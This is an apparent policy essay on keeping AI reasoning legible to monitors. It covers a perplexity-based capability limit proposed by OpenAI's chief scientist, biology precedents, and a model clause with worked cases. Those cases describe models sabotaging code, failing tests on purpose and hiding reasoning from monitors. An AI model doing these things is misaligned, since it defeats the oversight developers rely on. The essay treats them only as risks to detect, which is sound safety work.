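The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's monitors catch 90 percent of serious sabotage and a rival's catch 40 percent. OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 45 percent and still be more protective. If the rival then stopped monitoring, almost any monitor would satisfy the requirement, so the least careful developer would effectively set the minimum. The condition about overall risk is the main protection against this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. In a commitment to legible reasoning, an outside judge should decide, and the clause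 should set a minimum that doesn't fall with the rival's standards.

Developers can apply the opposite rule to evidence of danger, where preliminary evidence should be enough to justify more caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the attack on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment.

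### Pachocki's shared limit

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes that developers commit to staying within common limits on capability until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, "such as the development of a successor to CoT monitors". Pachocki hopes for a first limit, along with a statement of what developers must achieve before passing it, and eventually a framework for further limits.

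A successor to CoT monitors would therefore allow developers to build more capable models, but not necessarily to give up readable reasoning. If nobody developed a successor, the limit would remain, so every company that wants to go further has a reason to work on oversight. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki thinks a limit is urgent because AI could help produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring would keep up.

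The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Testers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, average these logarithms and reverse the sign. For *N* tokens, the result is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(actual token | earlier tokens).

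*L* is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. Lower values of both are better. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI's figures come from held-out parts of its own code. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

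| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began solving open maths problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The last row is a forecast, not the limit Pachocki proposes, as Exame (2026) points out. Pachocki also says it was not obvious in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular scores. So developers would have to choose a cautious step below current scores and study the models at that step before going on, because they can't set a limit by identifying the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

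### Objections to perplexity

A token can be a whole word for one model and part of a word for another, so companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's only because both companies use the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests using bits per byte for wider comparisons. Bits per byte is the loss divided by the average number of bytes in a token and by ln 2.

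Suppose model A has a loss of 0.80 with tokens that average four bytes, and model B has a loss of 0.90 with tokens that average five. Model A scores 0.80 / (4 × 0.693), or 0.29 bits per byte, and B scores 0.90 / (5 × 0.693), or 0.26. B predicts the text better although its loss per token is higher. The conversion doesn't correct for differences in training data. A company that trains its model on code similar to the test set will get a better score even if the model isn't more intelligent in general.

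Mint's *Explained* lists the drawbacks that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Companies are hard to compare by perplexity, which doesn't correspond directly to any useful task. Chain-of-thought reasoning also makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements will represent larger gains in intelligence, so later limits would have to be closer together.

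Perplexity has failed to reflect much of the progress in general capability. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all the progress came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. thezvi also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

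Perplexity ignores the gains that come from writing out more reasoning, but this is partly an advantage for protecting legible reasoning. It measures pretraining, which OpenAI has linked to better unwritten reasoning, so developers could use it as a warning of a decline in monitorability that a limit on architecture would miss. It would not detect the increase in Astra's control over its chain of thought during reinforcement learning, so developers would still need to test monitorability directly. Pachocki also wants other measurements alongside perplexity.

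The proposal has drawn some support. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural basis for limits. Another METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is a much better basis than computing power because many gains now come from using computing power more efficiently. But support for publishing scores does not imply support for a limit. Suleyman praised OpenAI's transparency and published Microsoft's score, and the limit would constrain Microsoft less at first because its published score is well above OpenAI's best. Anthropic had published no score, and thezvi thinks the rules that follow its recent stock market listing may prevent it from doing so before 14 December.

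PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that the proposal doesn't specify the monitoring milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, the proposal has a sensible default but no workable way to decide when it should end. A company could claim that almost any new monitor was a successor, or its rivals could reject every candidate. "Successor" should mean a tool that has passed a comparison with the reasoning text for each kind of misbehaviour, on a model of the type the developer wants to build.

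### Relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA

Biologists have relaxed a precautionary limit before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria could spread disease. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss how to resume them. Guidelines issued by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976 banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment. They also set requirements for using weakened organisms that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory.

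The NIH began relaxing these rules within three years. Experts at a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists also tested one of the feared cases in a high-containment laboratory by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. They found that the viral DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH eased the guidelines in a revision that took effect in January 1979, then again in 1980 and 1982. It moved classes of experiments to lower containment or exempted them, while keeping tighter rules for others.

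Under the revised guidelines, restrictions stayed in place by default. For major changes, the NIH had to publish the proposal, invite comments and consult its advisory committee. Its director then had to find that the change posed no significant risk to health or the environment. A developer could copy several parts of this procedure. It could test hidden reasoning on restricted prototypes while the commitment still applied to its products, and a judge could relax the commitment for one design while keeping it for the others.

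The comparison fails because the laboratory strain of *E. coli* did not become more capable each year, so a result from 1977 was still informative in 1980. A tool that works on one AI model may fail on the next. Bacteria also don't recognise tests or hide what they are doing. Researchers could examine the bacteria just as well after containment was relaxed, but a developer that gives up readable reasoning loses part of its ability to check whether doing so was safe. The NIH could also enforce its rules by withholding grants, but no outside body funds most frontier AI research.

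### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The primitive streak appears at about that point. This structure marks the start of the body plan, and once it has formed, an embryo can normally no longer split into twins. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

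For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos barely restricted researchers, because they couldn't keep embryos alive for nearly that long. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States grew them for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Calls to reconsider it soon followed. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer culture from its list of prohibited work. It called for public discussion and said that regulators could consider particular projects where the law allowed and the public broadly supported them. Britain's fertility regulator later recommended a limit of 28 days.

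The society could lift its prohibition by revising its guidelines. The British limit was set by an act of Parliament, so the regulator could only recommend a change, and the old limit continued by default. A sunset clause would have worked badly here. If Parliament had set the limit to expire after 20 years, it would have ended in 2010, six years before researchers came near it.

AI developers should expect something similar. A promise to avoid deep hidden reasoning is easy to keep while models that use it perform badly, and companies will ask to change the promise once those models perform well. The request may be made in good faith, since nobody can fully assess the benefits of an experiment they can't run. But the prospect of such requests is a reason to decide, before the limit becomes a disadvantage, what evidence would justify changing it.

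This comparison fails too, because the 14-day limit rests largely on a moral judgment about embryos, which no experiment can settle. Developers keep reasoning readable because it helps them oversee their models, so evidence about oversight can show whether they still need to. The embryo limit is also easy to measure, whereas experts disagree about how to measure hidden reasoning. More hidden reasoning might also make a model better at evading oversight, but growing embryos for an extra day would not help a laboratory evade its regulator.

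### A short model clause

The following clause combines an evidence trigger with a default that keeps the commitment in force. The periods and numbers are only illustrations.

1. Trigger. The developer may apply to give up readable reasoning if a replacement matches a monitor that reads the text of the developer's best recent readable model. The replacement must do so for every listed kind of misbehaviour, within five percentage points and with a catch rate of at least 60 percent, on prototypes of three sizes. A rival's conduct can justify only a limited relaxation, for training runs that begin within 12 months. A fall in monitorability never justifies looser terms, and the developer must restrict the affected model.
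2. Judge. An outside evaluator and a public authority must both approve, and the developer has to prove its case. If either misses its deadline, a substitute that the parties named in advance takes its place.
3. Notice. The developer publishes its application at least six months before the main training run. The judges decide within four months and give reasons.
4. Overlap. During the notice period, the developer runs the replacement and the text monitor together on a readable model. For 12 months after it starts using the new model, it keeps a readable one ready to take over, and it tests the replacement every three months for as long as it relies on it.
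5. Default. The commitment continues unless both judges approve a change, and the same rule applies to amendments of this clause. An approval covers one design up to a stated size, and ends if the developer misses a test or the replacement falls below the minimum.

Naming substitutes keeps a missed deadline from counting as refusal or consent. Until a public authority can take part, the evaluator would decide alone.

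### A tool that works

Suppose a company applies in January to train a latent-reasoning model in July. It has built an interpretability tool and compares it with a text monitor at the same false-alarm rate:

| Misbehaviour | Text monitor catches | Tool catches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tests | 85% | 88% | Pass |
| Sabotaging the company's code | 80% | 77% | Pass, within the margin |
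| Failing a test on purpose | 30% | 50% | Fail, below the minimum |

The judges refuse in April because the tool would miss half of the deliberate failures, even though the text monitor misses more. The company should start using both monitors on its readable models immediately. It improves the tool and applies again in September. The judges test the tool on new cases, and it catches 66 percent of the deliberate failures. It still passes the other tests, and the judges approve.

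The company starts using the latent model the following summer. Six months later, after further training, the tool catches only 55 percent of planted sabotage, so the approval ends and the company switches to the readable model. It loses some capability for a while, but because it kept that model ready, it doesn't have to choose between shutting down and working without oversight. A similar failure after the 12 months of overlap would be much more damaging, so a company whose replacement is still changing quickly should keep the readable model for longer.

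### A rival that defects

In another case, a competitor releases a model with deep hidden reasoning that does the same work for a third of the price. An automatic rival trigger would free every other company from the commitment the same day. Under the model clause they remain bound, and one of them applies for permission to run its models' layers twice for each token.

The company has to show how much of the price difference comes from hidden reasoning. If its matched prototypes reproduce the results in *SMELT*, two passes will reduce the computing power needed for training by at most about 18 percent, far too little to explain the rival's price. The judges might still allow two passes as a small relaxation, but they would not let the company copy the rival's design without evidence that it could oversee the result.

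The relaxation covers only training runs that begin within 12 months. After that, the company needs a new approval to train another model. It can keep using the model it has already trained as long as the model still passes the sabotage tests, because a clause that forced the company to destroy an expensive and well-monitored model would be hard to enforce. If the rival returns to the agreement in the meantime, the judges can decline to renew the relaxation.

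The clause is weakest if the rival's advantage is large, comes from hidden reasoning, and persists. A voluntary agreement can't stop a company from leaving when it thinks the alternative is bankruptcy. But under this clause, the company would have to break a published promise openly, and couldn't claim that the rival's defection had released it from that promise. Other companies and governments could then decide how to respond to the first two defectors before more companies defect.

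### A sudden fall in monitorability

Suppose a new model has the same architecture as the last one, but the monitor catches only 55 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, down from 85. The developer doesn't need anyone's permission to become more cautious. It keeps the model away from internal code, research and monitoring systems while it looks for the cause.

With 100 cases per model, a fall from 85 to 80 might be chance, because it is within one standard error of the difference (about 5.4 points). The developer should run more tests before drawing conclusions. A fall of 30 points is almost five standard errors and is very unlikely to be chance.

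If the cause is reversible, such as an accidental reward for tidy reasoning, the developer doesn't need to abandon the commitment. It repairs the model and lifts the restriction once the catch rate has recovered.

The difficult case is a decline caused by better pretraining, because the developer can't undo it without making the model less capable. The developer could add other monitors or allow only low-risk uses, such as answering questions without access to tools. But if each new model is harder to monitor than the last, these restrictions will amount to a limit on useful capability, much like the one Pachocki proposes. Companies will be reluctant to sign a clause that does this, and some may insist on a sunset date. A review date would be a better compromise, with the restrictions continuing until the parties agree on something else.
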